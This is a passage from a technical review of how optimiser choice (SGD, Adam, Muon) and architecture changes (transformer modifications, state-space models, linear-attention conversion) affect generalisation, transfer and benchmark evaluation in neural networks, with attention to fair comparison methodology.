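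Poor tuning distorts transfer tests as well as speed tests. A badly tuned model ends with a higher loss, and models that do worse in-distribution usually do worse on shifted data too. The tester might then conclude that the other optimiser produces more robust models, when its model was only better trained. This is the reason for comparing models at equal loss.

To match the losses, it is safer to train a new model with the faster optimiser on fewer tokens, with a complete learning-rate schedule, than to take an earlier checkpoint of the better model. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip late in training, as the learning rate decays, so an unfinished model is a poor match for a finished one. The new model will have seen less data, so the comparison after equal training is still necessary. With runs of several lengths for each optimiser, the tester can plot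 the score on shifted data against the in-distribution loss and see whether the optimisers follow different curves.

### What SGD learns first

Dividing out the singular values makes Muon fast, but it may also remove something useful. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) study the simplicity bias of gradient descent, its tendency to learn simple solutions first and add complexity step by step. Their theory covers networks with two linear layers that start from very small weights. If a pattern in the data has strength s, and σ(t) is how much of it the network has learned by time t, then

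gradient descent: σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ(0) − 1) · e^(−2st))

Spectral GD: σ(t) = min(t², s)

Spectral GD is a simplified Muon that has no momentum (the running average of gradients) and uses the exact decomposition. The table applies the formulas to a strong pattern (s = 4) and a weak one (s = 1), with σ(0) = 0.001 for gradient descent.

| Time | Gradient descent, strong | Gradient descent, weak | Spectral GD, strong | Spectral GD, weak |
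|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

At time 2, gradient descent has learned the strong pattern almost perfectly and hardly any of the weak one. Spectral GD has no such stage. Times are not comparable between the two methods because each has its own learning rate. Both eventually learn everything in this linear problem, so the final models can differ only on a task with more than one solution. Dragutinović and colleagues built three such tasks.

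In the digit-and-pixel task, a small network classifies handwritten digits. Each training image also has one extra pixel whose position indicates the correct digit, so the network can use the handwritten shape, the pixel or both. One test set omits the extra pixel. In another, the pixel indicates the wrong digit, so the network's answers show which cue it relies on more. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each optimiser.

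At the standard pixel brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits alone. When the digit and the pixel disagreed, the final SGD model followed the digit more often and the final Muon model followed the pixel more often. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD on digits alone. The theory predicts this, because SGD concentrates on whichever cue is stronger, and a bright enough pixel is stronger than the digit. So neither optimiser is better with misleading cues in general, and a test at only one brightness would not have shown the reversal.

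Peak accuracy is a generous measure because finding the peak requires the shifted test data. But at the standard brightness, the final models' choices between conflicting cues support the same conclusion. Simple classifiers trained on the last hidden layer could also recover both cues from either network, so both networks had learned both cues and the optimiser changed only which one they used. Changing the data also had a large effect. When 5% or 10% of the training images lacked the pixel, peak accuracy on digits alone was almost perfect with SGD, Muon and Adam, although the networks' preferred cue still depended on the optimiser and the brightness.

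The routing task is closer to a test of composition. A linear network has seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven outputs, each with its own decoder. All of them share one hidden layer. The network must map each number to a fixed vector, whichever source and output are in use. Training covers only 14 of the 49 source-output pairs, but each source and each output appears in two.

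Both SGD and Spectral GD fit the 14 training pairs perfectly, but only SGD also produced the right vectors for the 35 unseen pairs. The hidden layer's weights had an approximate rank of 4 after SGD, which is all the task needs, and a much higher effective rank after Spectral GD. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute the difference to how each optimiser treats connections that many pairs share. Under SGD, these connections get larger gradients and grow faster, so a shared solution develops faster than separate ones. Spectral GD evens out the gradients and removes this advantage. The experiment shows the difference in transfer only for the simplified Muon and a network without nonlinearities.

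In the cycle task, a small transformer predicts the next number in sequences that go round a circle of eight numbers with a fixed skip, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 for skip 2. Training covers the skips 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test is skip −2, as in 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The model learned skip −2 nearly as well as skip 2 when trained with SGD, but did poorly on skip −2 when trained with Muon. The same difference appeared when the experimenters held out skip −1 instead, and with three or four attention heads per layer instead of two.

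The result is fragile in other respects. SGD also failed on the unseen skip when the experimenters made any one of four changes:

- replacing the squared-error loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models
- adding layer normalisation
- adding feed-forward layers
- reducing the rank of each attention head from 12 to 8 or 4

Transformer language models normally include normalisation and feed-forward layers, so SGD may have no advantage there. Most language model developers choose between AdamW and Muon, and the task gives no reason to prefer AdamW, because Adam and AdamW also failed in the original set-up.

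Muon's failure may also reflect poor tuning. For this task, Dragutinović and colleagues report one learning rate for Muon and describe no search, whereas they raised SGD's rate in the first layer because the model did not learn otherwise. In a further experiment, they had AdamW update the attention heads one after another to imitate SGD's gradual learning. The model then did better on skip −2, which supports their explanation, but its success varied greatly with the learning rate. Failure at a single learning rate is therefore weak evidence against Muon.

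### Evidence in favour of Muon

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion with larger models and more realistic data. They trained a convolutional ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) to classify ImageNet images, and two sizes of GPT-2 on web text. They tuned each optimiser's learning rate by the same procedure. They tested the classifiers on photos with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and the language models on text with typing errors.

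| Model and measure | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted photos | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted photos | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), perplexity on misspelled text | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium (354 million), perplexity on misspelled text | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The text models have no SGD entries because SGD does not train them effectively. The figures are averages over three seeds, except for GPT-2 Medium, which had one run.

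Muon had the best average in every row. Its lead over Adam on ViT-S was about nine standard errors, but its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 was only about two, which is weak evidence with three seeds. SGD was also slightly better than Muon on two of the four families of corruption on ResNet-18. The choice between SGD and Adam mattered more than the choice of Muon, and which of the two was better depended on the architecture. SGD beat Adam by 3.4 points on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but lost to it by 4.9 points on ViT-S, a transformer.

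Features learned with Muon also transferred well to new tasks. Ruan and colleagues froze the image classifiers and trained only a new output layer to recognise satellite images, food, flowers or cars. The classifiers trained with Muon matched or beat those trained with the other optimisers in all eight combinations of model and task. After fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, language models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity than those pretrained with Adam.

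These experiments give the models the same training budget but do not match their loss. If Muon's models were also better on clean data, some or all of their lead on corrupted data may reflect better general accuracy rather than robustness. On misspelled text, Muon's lead with the smaller GPT-2 is ln(39.7/37.9) ≈ 0.05 in loss. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of six optimisers, trained a model of the same size on text from the same collection and found a difference in loss of about 0.07 between Adam and Muon on clean text, presumably in Muon's favour. The training runs differed, so the comparison is rough, but a lead of 0.05 on misspelled text is no larger than one would expect from a generally better model.

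Both language models were also trained without weight decay. Wen and colleagues consider some weight decay essential in pretraining, so both optimisers may have performed below their best. The difference between them could grow or shrink with better settings.

Ruan and colleagues do compare the optimisers at equal loss in theory. In their mathematical model, each class has a feature of strength a that it shares with its group (dogs, for example) and one of strength b that is its own (beagles). Let ρ be how strongly the classifier separates groups, divided by how strongly it separates the n classes within a group. Then

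ρ(Muon) = √(a²n + b²) / b

ρ(Adam) = 1 + an/b

With a = b and 100 classes per group, ρ is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. At equal loss, a lower ρ means a larger average margin, the amount by which the right class's score exceeds that of the best wrong class. With a larger margin, it takes more noise to change the answer. The proof covers a one-layer linear classifier trained without momentum on a very large number of classes. It concerns margins, not accuracy on corrupted data.

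### Effective rank as a substitute for a shifted test

To explain the transfer results, Ruan and colleagues measured how many directions a network's hidden states use. If σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

The effective rank is 2 when two directions have equal shares, and about 1.4 when the split is 90% and 10%. In ViT-S, the effective rank averaged over layers was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. The paper interprets the higher rank as a sign of richer features that suit new tasks.

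Effective rank doesn't reliably predict which optimiser will transfer better, though it can be measured without shifted data. In ViT-S, SGD had a higher effective rank than Adam but did worse on corrupted photos and new tasks. In the routing task, the solution that generalised had low rank. When Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of a digit task in sequence, Shampoo, a matrix-based optimiser, gave the best average accuracy and a lower effective rank than SGD or AdamW. A high rank may help when the new task needs features that the old one did not, while a low rank may help when all the tasks share one rule. Testers can use effective rank to look for an explanation of their results, but they still need the shifted test.

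### How both results can hold

| | Dragutinović and colleagues | Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small networks that train in minutes | Image classifiers and GPT-2 models with 11 to 354 million parameters |
| Main comparison | Muon or Spectral GD with SGD | Muon with Adam, and with SGD for images |
| Shift | Unseen combinations; a shortcut that stops working | Noise, blur and typing errors; new tasks after further training |
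| Held equal | Data and architecture; near-perfect fit to the training data in the routing task | Data, architecture and training budget |

These results need not conflict, because they compare Muon with different optimisers. Muon's clearest failures are relative to SGD, which can't yet train large language models reliably, as Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge. In the transformer, where they also tried Adam, Adam failed too. The results in Muon's favour on text are relative to Adam. SGD may therefore be best at finding shared rules in small networks, while Muon is still the better choice for a language model.

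The shifts also favour different kinds of learning. Noise and typing errors destroy some cues and leave others, so a network that has learned many cues has more left to use. The routing task tests unseen pairs, so the network must find one rule behind all the training pairs, and learning each pair separately is a disadvantage. This would explain why learning everything at an equal rate helps in one study and hurts in the other, although neither study tests the explanation directly. An experimenter could test it by evaluating Ruan and colleagues' models on unseen combinations, at equal loss and with each optimiser tuned.

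### Relative Generalization Invariance

Zhang and colleagues' finding that a new optimiser moves the loss on all passages by almost the same amount suggests smaller differences than either study does. They call this pattern Relative Generalization Invariance. It holds between two models θ and θ′ if, for any two tokens d and d′ of the validation text,

L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′)

where L is the loss. This is the same as requiring that L(θ, d) − L(θ′, d) be constant, so one model is better than the other by the same amount on every token.

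They tested this on batches of text instead of single tokens. If a and b are the two models' losses on each batch, after subtracting each model's average, the agreement is

r = 2 · cov(a, b) / (var(a) + var(b))

An r of 1 means that the losses differ only by a constant. Unlike an ordinary correlation, r also falls if one model's losses vary more than the other's. If b is always twice a, the correlation is 1 but r is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues treat r above 0.95 as approximate invariance. The baseline used Adam, the standard architecture and web text.

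| What differs from the baseline | Does the invariance hold? |
|---|---|
| Optimiser: Lion, Adam-mini, Muon, Soap or Scion | Yes, after about 2,000 steps |
| The other optimiser's learning rate, from 0.25 to 1.25 times its best value | Yes, but it may take longer to appear |
| Independently drawn starting values | Yes, after about 2,000 steps |
| Attention without position information, with a penalty for distance, or limited to nearby tokens | Yes |
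| Other activation functions in the feed-forward layers | Yes |
| Width of 384 instead of 768 | Yes |
| Width of 64 instead of 768 | No |
| Training on C4, another collection of web text | Agreement rises for a time, then falls again |
| Training on academic papers or source code | No |

The architecture rows also compare models with different optimisers. The result held for models with up to 4.5 billion parameters. It does not contradict Dragutinović and colleagues, because SGD was not among the six optimisers.

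The invariance weakens when the validation text differs from the training text. For models trained on web text, agreement stayed high on C4. It was lower on academic papers and source code, though it generally rose there during training. It did not appear on random tokens. The evidence is therefore strongest for text like the training data, but evidence from shifted text matters more for testing transfer.

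Similar relative loss doesn't prove equal compositional skill either. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on combining two operations, and one model gives the right token only a seventh of the probability that the other does. Its loss on those tokens is higher by ln 7 ≈ 1.9, which is a severe failure. But its average loss is only 0.002 higher, far less than the difference of 0.07 between Adam and Muon. If such tokens are spread evenly over the batches, they raise the loss of each batch by the same amount, and r doesn't change. The definition would rule out such a failure because it applies to single tokens, but the measurement on batches can't.

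The loss also measures each prediction given the correct preceding text, so it doesn't show how errors build up when a model continues from its own earlier steps. The networks may reach similar losses in different ways, since Zhang and colleagues found that the parameters and hidden states of models trained by different optimisers became less alike during training. To test whether models still compose operations when the optimiser changes, an experimenter could train Pruthi and colleagues' string-operation models with each of the six optimisers and score only the held-out sequences.

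### Changing the optimiser at fine-tuning

Developers who adapt an existing model can't change the optimiser that pretrained it, but they can fine-tune it with a different one. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) conclude that full fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimiser as pretraining. Dragutinović and colleagues report that Liu, Wang and Zhang also found that GPT-2 memorises more when pretrained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. Developers should therefore measure retention of old skills and success on new data separately.

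The optimiser can affect how much a network forgets even if it is not switched during training. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits two classes at a time, discarding the earlier images at each stage. With Adam, the final network was accurate only on the last pair of digits, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, the network kept some of its accuracy on the earlier pairs.

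If it matters whether fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining, a test with only one fine-tuning optimiser can mislead. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned all their language models with Adam to isolate the effect of pretraining, so only the models pretrained with Muon changed optimiser. They measured perplexity on the new instructions, and the Muon models still did better. A measure of forgetting might have put those models at a disadvantage.

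Four combinations separate the effects. The figures here are invented accuracies on an old skill after fine-tuning on a new task:

| | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with Adam | 70% | 66% |
| Pretrained with Muon | 67% | 72% |

A tester who fine-tuned only with Adam would see 70% for models pretrained with Adam and 67% for those pretrained with Muon, and conclude that pretraining with Muon makes a model forget more. Averaged over both fine-tuning optimisers, pretraining with Muon is 1.5 points better (69.5% against 68%). Keeping the same optimiser for both stages has a larger effect, 4.5 points (71% against 66.5%). Each of the four optimiser combinations needs its own tuning, because the best learning rate for fine-tuning may depend on how the model was pretrained.

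## Replacing the architecture

As with the optimiser, developers can replace the architecture before or after pretraining. In *retraining*, they train a different network from scratch on the same data. This tests whether the training recipe produces the capability in another architecture. In *conversion*, they replace part of a trained network, keep the remaining weights, and train the result a little more. This tests whether the trained model keeps the capability.

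Results from a converted network cannot replace results from one trained from scratch, or the reverse. A converted network may have a skill that it would never have learned from scratch, because its inherited weights already supported it. It may also lack a skill that full training would have produced, because the training after conversion was too short.

### What to match when retraining

Researchers can easily give both networks the same text in the same order, but often can't match both parameters and compute. For example, the original network might have 12 layers with separate weights, while the new one applies a single layer 12 times. A layer's parameters and its compute per token both grow with the square of its width, so the shared layer must be √12 ≈ 3.5 times as wide to have as many parameters as the original network. The table's figures are multiples of the original network's, and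 they exclude the embeddings and the part of attention's compute that grows with the length of the text.

| Network | Parameters | Compute per token | Training tokens at equal total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One shared layer, same width | 1/12 | 1 | 1 |
| One shared layer, 3.5 times as wide | 1 | 12 | 1/12 |

The narrow shared network may lack a capability because it has too few parameters, and the wide one may lack it because it was trained on too little text. Running both versions is the best available check.

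Experimenters face a similar choice about tuning, and either option is legitimate. Using the same settings for both networks tests whether the new architecture works as a drop-in replacement, but the settings usually suit the original better. Tuning each network separately tests whether the new architecture can work at all. This takes more compute, and a network with more adjustable settings has more chances of a lucky result.

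### Most modifications brought no gain

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published modifications of the transformer in one codebase. They compared each with a baseline of 223 million parameters, matching parameter count or compute where possible and keeping almost all settings the same. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement.

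The modifications that helped in Narang and colleagues' tests were mostly either small changes, such as a different activation function, or changes that made the model larger or slower. Several others that helped came from the codebase the team was using, which suggests that gains depend on details of the implementation. To rule out mistakes in their own code, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it. Six replied, and all six confirmed it was correct.

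Poor tuning could also explain the failures, so the original study tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Under the shared settings, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. The study then tried 25 other configurations. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which updated the study, reports that 23 of these still did worse than the baseline. This is good evidence that poor tuning does not explain the Universal Transformer's failure, but it is weak evidence about the other architectures.

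### The 2026 update

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 newer modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). They trained each model, with about 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. Compute per step differed by at most 0.13%. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading.

To measure the noise floor, they trained the baseline with three seeds, which scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The mean is 48.29% and the standard deviation 0.208 points. They then expressed each modification's distance from the baseline in standard deviations:

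z = (score − 48.29) / 0.208

Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. With 19 tests, some of these differences could be due to chance, so Zhao and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Two of the improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant, as did five of the six declines.

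| Modification | What it changes | Score at 1.2 billion parameters | Score at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| HybridNorm | Normalises before attention but after the feed-forward block | 49.0% | Diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the vectors that attention compares | 48.8% | 51.3% |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Also changes the activation function | 48.6% | 51.6% |
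| HyperConnections | Carries information between layers in two streams | 46.3% | Diverged |
| SSMax | Rescales attention scores by the length of the text | 42.1% | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | Removes the rule that attention weights sum to one | 32.2% | 31.9% |

Softpick is a small change to softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. It subtracts 1/n from each weight, where n is the number of tokens, and sets negative results to zero. With four tokens and weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the first weight becomes 0.45 and the others become zero.

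The evidence for the two survivors, HybridNorm and Softpick, is weaker than the corrected p-values suggest, because the formula treats the standard deviation as exact although it comes from only three runs. A t-test that allows for this gives HybridNorm's single run a p-value of about 0.11 before correction. The evidence for Softpick is stronger because Zhao and colleagues trained it with three seeds, and all three runs beat every baseline run. Their own t-test on those runs gives p = 0.005, which becomes about 0.10 after multiplying by 19.

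It is also unclear which sources of variation the noise floor includes. According to the main text, the seeds changed both the data order and the starting values, but according to the appendix, the data order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the measured spread leaves out variation from data order.

### A survivor that failed at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters, again on 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The nine modifications that finished training all kept the direction of their effect, with seven above the baseline and two below. Among those seven, Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the new leader was QK-Norm with GeGLU, whose gain at the smaller size had been within the noise.

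The seven gains are not independent evidence, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once and measured every gain against that run. If that run scored 0.4 points too low by chance, every gain is 0.4 points too large. The smallest gain was 0.9 points, so there probably is an improvement.

HybridNorm's training failed at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. The gradients were about as large as the baseline's until shortly before each failure. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to a known instability in deep networks that normalise after a block, and this model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one.

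An unlucky seed probably didn't cause the three failures, since they all occurred in the same period. The learning rate could be the cause, because it stayed the same although the network had grown. HybridNorm is therefore not a drop-in improvement at this size, but it might train with other settings.

Some of the negative results are similarly limited. The HyperConnections paper reported gains in a far larger model of a different type, and Zhao and colleagues tested a version that leaves out part of the original design. Their results cover only their own implementations, at 1 to 3 billion parameters and with one training recipe.

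Validation loss also didn't track benchmark scores closely. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its benchmark score was 16 points lower. SSMax's loss was 3.0% higher and its score 6 points lower. Relative Generalization Invariance held under moderate changes of architecture, but it describes loss, so it can't rule out benchmark gaps like these.

### Attention and state-space models

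State-space models replace attention altogether. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A state-space model, such as Mamba, compresses the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size and updates that state at each new token. Long texts therefore take much less compute and memory to process.

A fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy. A random string over an alphabet of 32 letters carries five bits per letter, so a model with a 1,000-bit state can't reliably copy more than 200 letters. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the number of likely outputs keeps growing with the difficulty of a task, any model with fixed memory eventually fails, however long a chain of thought it writes.

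Real states are much larger than 1,000 bits, but the difference between the architectures also appears in trained models. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier comparisons. Jelassi and colleagues found that pretrained transformers were far better at copying and retrieving text from the prompt than state-space models with similar perplexity. In models with 160 million parameters, transformers learned to copy text with a hundredth of the training data that Mamba needed. Waleffe and colleagues found that, in models with 8 billion parameters, Mamba matched or beat transformers on standard language tasks but did significantly worse on tasks that depend on recall. Making 7–8% of the layers attention layers closed the gap.

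In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to test recall in isolation. They tuned the learning rate for each architecture. Each input listed 32 pairs and ended with a query. In a shorter example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3.

They also tested how each network finds the answer. They replaced the queried key in the list, so the network could no longer answer. Then, between the first and second layers, they restored the original internal state at a single position. If restoring the state at the value ("3") brings the answer back, the first layer linked the key to its value there. If restoring the state at the query (the last "C") brings the answer back, the first layer had already fetched it.

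| Architecture | Probability of the right answer | After restoring the value position | After restoring the query position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based (short convolutions and linear attention) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

(The figures are for the widest models.)

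Mamba and Based are fairly close in accuracy but reach the answer in different ways, so they may fail under different shifts. Mamba also failed to learn this task without its short convolution, a minor component that mixes each token with the few before it. The result of comparing attention with state-space models can therefore depend on a component that is neither.

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, show in theory that neither family is better at everything. They measure how much extra error a model accumulates compared with an ideal predictor:

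regret = Σₜ [loss of the model at step t − loss of the ideal predictor at step t]

State-space models need less memory to combine items at known positions, but to find an item by its content they need exponentially more width than softmax attention for the same regret. These results are about what each architecture can represent, which it may not learn in training.

The ranking of architectures can also depend on whether a model has tools. Malach and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia, a transformer, to fix bugs in codebases of up to 16 files. Pythia did better on small codebases, but Mamba did better on codebases larger than those in training if it had learned from examples in which an agent repeatedly ran the code and edited a few files at a time. The files served as external memory, so Mamba did not have to hold everything in its state.

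### How conversion to linear attention works

Most conversions replace softmax attention with linear attention, which also has a fixed-size state. For the token at position t, softmax attention compares a query qₜ with every key kᵢ up to that point and averages the values vᵢ:

oₜ = Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d)

Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ), where φ is a function that the new layer can learn. The query then moves outside the sums:

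oₜ = φ(qₜ)ᵀS / φ(qₜ)ᵀz, where S = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ and z = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)

The model stores only S and z, and it updates them by adding one term per token. With 128 numbers in each key, value and φ(k), softmax attention stores 256 numbers per token, or about 8.2 million after 32,000 tokens, while linear attention stores 16,512 at any length. However, S has room for at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys, and beyond that the values start to interfere with one another. Arda and colleagues prove that linear attention of any fixed depth can't reliably find items by content in their setting, however wide it is.

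No φ of finite size reproduces the exponential exactly, so the converted model needs further training:

1. Replace attention in most or all layers, and copy every weight that still fits.
2. Train only the new layers to imitate the old ones, by matching either their outputs or their attention weights.
3. Train more of the network to predict text, or to match the original model's predictions.

*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado et al., 2025) cites reports that this conversion takes 0.02% or less of the original training data. That is too little to learn most capabilities from scratch, so a capability that reappears probably comes from the inherited weights. An experimenter can check this by giving the same training to a randomly initialised model with the new architecture and seeing whether the capability appears.

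### When the old component does the work

Many conversions keep some softmax attention. In each layer, LoLCATs, a leading method, uses softmax attention for a sliding window of recent tokens and linear attention for everything earlier. In Benfeghoul and colleagues' version, the window has 64 tokens and each type of attention contributes half of the output.

Such hybrids score almost as well as the original models. To test whether this is evidence that linear attention can replace softmax attention, Benfeghoul and colleagues switched off one component at a time in the finished hybrids. The table gives average accuracy on six common benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33%.

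| Active components | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B (published LoLCATs model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 68.3% | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Window and linear attention | 65.5% | 67.6% | 71.1% |
| Window only | 65.6% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Linear attention only | 34.8% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| No attention | 34.4% | 34.2% | 33.9% |

The "window only" row is the most informative. Two of the three models did slightly better without linear attention, so the new component can't have been responsible for their scores. The "linear attention only" row is harder to interpret because these networks had trained with both components. Removing the window may have disrupted the later layers even if the linear component held useful information.

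Saying that Llama3-8B "ignores the linear component" is slightly too strong. Removing linear attention lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, from 71.6% to 65.1%, a drop that an average over six tasks can hide.

Benfeghoul and colleagues trace most of the problem to the second step of the conversion, in which LoLCATs trains the two components together to match the original output. The window can do most of that alone. When they trained only the linear attention in Mistral-7B, it scored 47% on its own, compared with 35% after joint training. Both Llama models recovered less, so the result depended on the model family, as it did with random rewards.

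They propose three remedies:

- Train linear attention alone and add the window only when the model is in use.
- Train linear attention alone first, then briefly fine-tune both components together.
- Switch off the window at random during fine-tuning, for example 90% of the time at first and 50% later.

With the third remedy, models scored well below the full hybrid when only the window was active, so linear attention was now contributing. All three remedies recovered over 95% of the original performance, but they were tested on the same short benchmarks. These results therefore don't show that the new component works on long texts, which are the reason for the conversion.

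### Long texts and long answers

*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents a conversion method, OPAL, and tests earlier converted models on long texts. Models that scored well on short benchmarks often did badly at mathematics and at retrieving one or more facts hidden in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of text.

| Converted model | Retrieval, original → converted | Mathematics, original → converted |
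|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | 100.0% → 0.1% | 49.0% → 10.6% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | 99.8% → 67.9% | 36.0% → 21.6% |
| HypeNet-5B | 99.9% → 58.0% | 58.5% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with OPAL | 99.9% → 100.0% | 81.1% → 67.6% |
| MiMo-7B with OPAL | 97.0% → 97.7% | 77.3% → 72.2% |

(Raje and colleagues give two different values for some of their competition scores, but this changes the averages by less than a point.)

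OPAL keeps 9 of 36 attention layers and replaces the others with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that can overwrite old entries:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here α makes old entries fade and β controls how strongly the layer replaces them. If kₜ has length one and β is 1, the layer erases whatever it had stored under that key and writes the new value.

Raje and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the text the model trains on after conversion. The converted model trains on correct text, but in use it continues from its own output. A mistake enters the compressed state and affects every later prediction, and the model has not been trained to recover. OPAL therefore adds a training stage in which the converted model writes its own answers and the original model provides the target prediction for every token.

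A controlled comparison supports this explanation. Three copies of the converted Qwen3-4B were trained on 400 million more tokens, each on text from a different source. On MATH-500, the copy trained on its own answers scored 87.0%, the copy trained on the original model's answers scored 80.0%, and the copy trained on existing text scored 78.1%. On the AIME 2024 competition, the scores were 33.3%, 17.5% and 17.1%, respectively.

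The perfect retrieval score is less impressive than it looks, because OPAL's extra training included synthetic retrieval tasks of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The test is close to in-distribution and stops at the longest length in training. The score also doesn't show which layers do the retrieving. The nine attention layers can still access every earlier token, so they could be doing all of it.

On short common-sense benchmarks, OPAL's two models also recovered only part of the original performance, 87% and 94%. The converted Qwen3-4B lost more on these questions than on retrieval, so a model that passes a long-context test still needs testing on short tasks.

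### Lost knowledge or a damaged interface

A converted model may fail a test because it has lost the relevant knowledge, or because it still has the knowledge but can no longer express it in the required format. *Stuck on "A"* (Bao, 2026) calls the second problem "interface injury" and proposes a way to detect it.

Bao converted 21 of the 28 attention layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. After conversion training, the new model's loss on ordinary text was only 0.13 higher than the original's. But on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, it scored 28.8%, compared with 50.6% for the original and 25% for guessing.

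The diagnostic presents each question four times and rotates the options, so that the right answer appears once under each letter. A model that follows the content changes its letter as the options move. A model that always answers "A" gets every question right exactly once. Bao used 161 questions:

| | Original | After conversion | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all rotations | 66.5% | 36.2% | 53.7% |
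| Answers that were "A" | – | 81.1% | 58.5% |
| Questions with the same letter in all four rotations | – | 106 | 47 |
| C-Eval | 50.6% | 28.8% | 41.3% |

The rotations show that the converted model mostly chose answers by their letter. They can't show that it retained the knowledge needed to answer correctly, because a model that had lost it might also default to "A". The repair provides better evidence of what the model retained. Bao trained the model for 1,000 steps to match the original's answers, mostly on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were balanced across the four letters. None of the questions overlapped with C-Eval.

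The gain probably did not come from more training in general, because another 1,000 steps on ordinary text raised the C-Eval score to at most 30.5%, and the repair made the loss on ordinary text slightly worse. Much of the knowledge had therefore probably survived. The repair closed about 57% of the gap to the original, and the cause of the rest is unknown. Scoring the text of each option without letters would help separate the two explanations, but Bao did not do this.

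The scoring method can hide damage as well as exaggerate it. Bao cites Kostelec and Guo (2026), whose converted model scored within 0.2 points of the original when they compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options. When both models had to write out their answers, the converted model scored 20.8 points lower.

Programming errors can also look like lost capabilities. Bao's new layers at first did not use the stored state during generation, so the output was nonsense from the second token on. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the stored state would catch such an error before benchmarking.

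Bao also claims that "persona alignment" survives conversion, but he trained the model to adopt the persona, an assistant called Qingyi, only after the conversion and repair. Its C-Eval score stayed within the noise (41.3% before the persona training, 41.8% after). This shows that a converted model can acquire a persona without a measurable loss on this exam, but it doesn't show that conversion preserves an existing one. To test that, an experimenter would have to convert a model that already has the persona, or already refuses harmful requests, and compare its behaviour before and after. The evidence also comes from one small model and one seed, and Bao used C-Eval repeatedly to choose between versions, which tends to inflate the final score.

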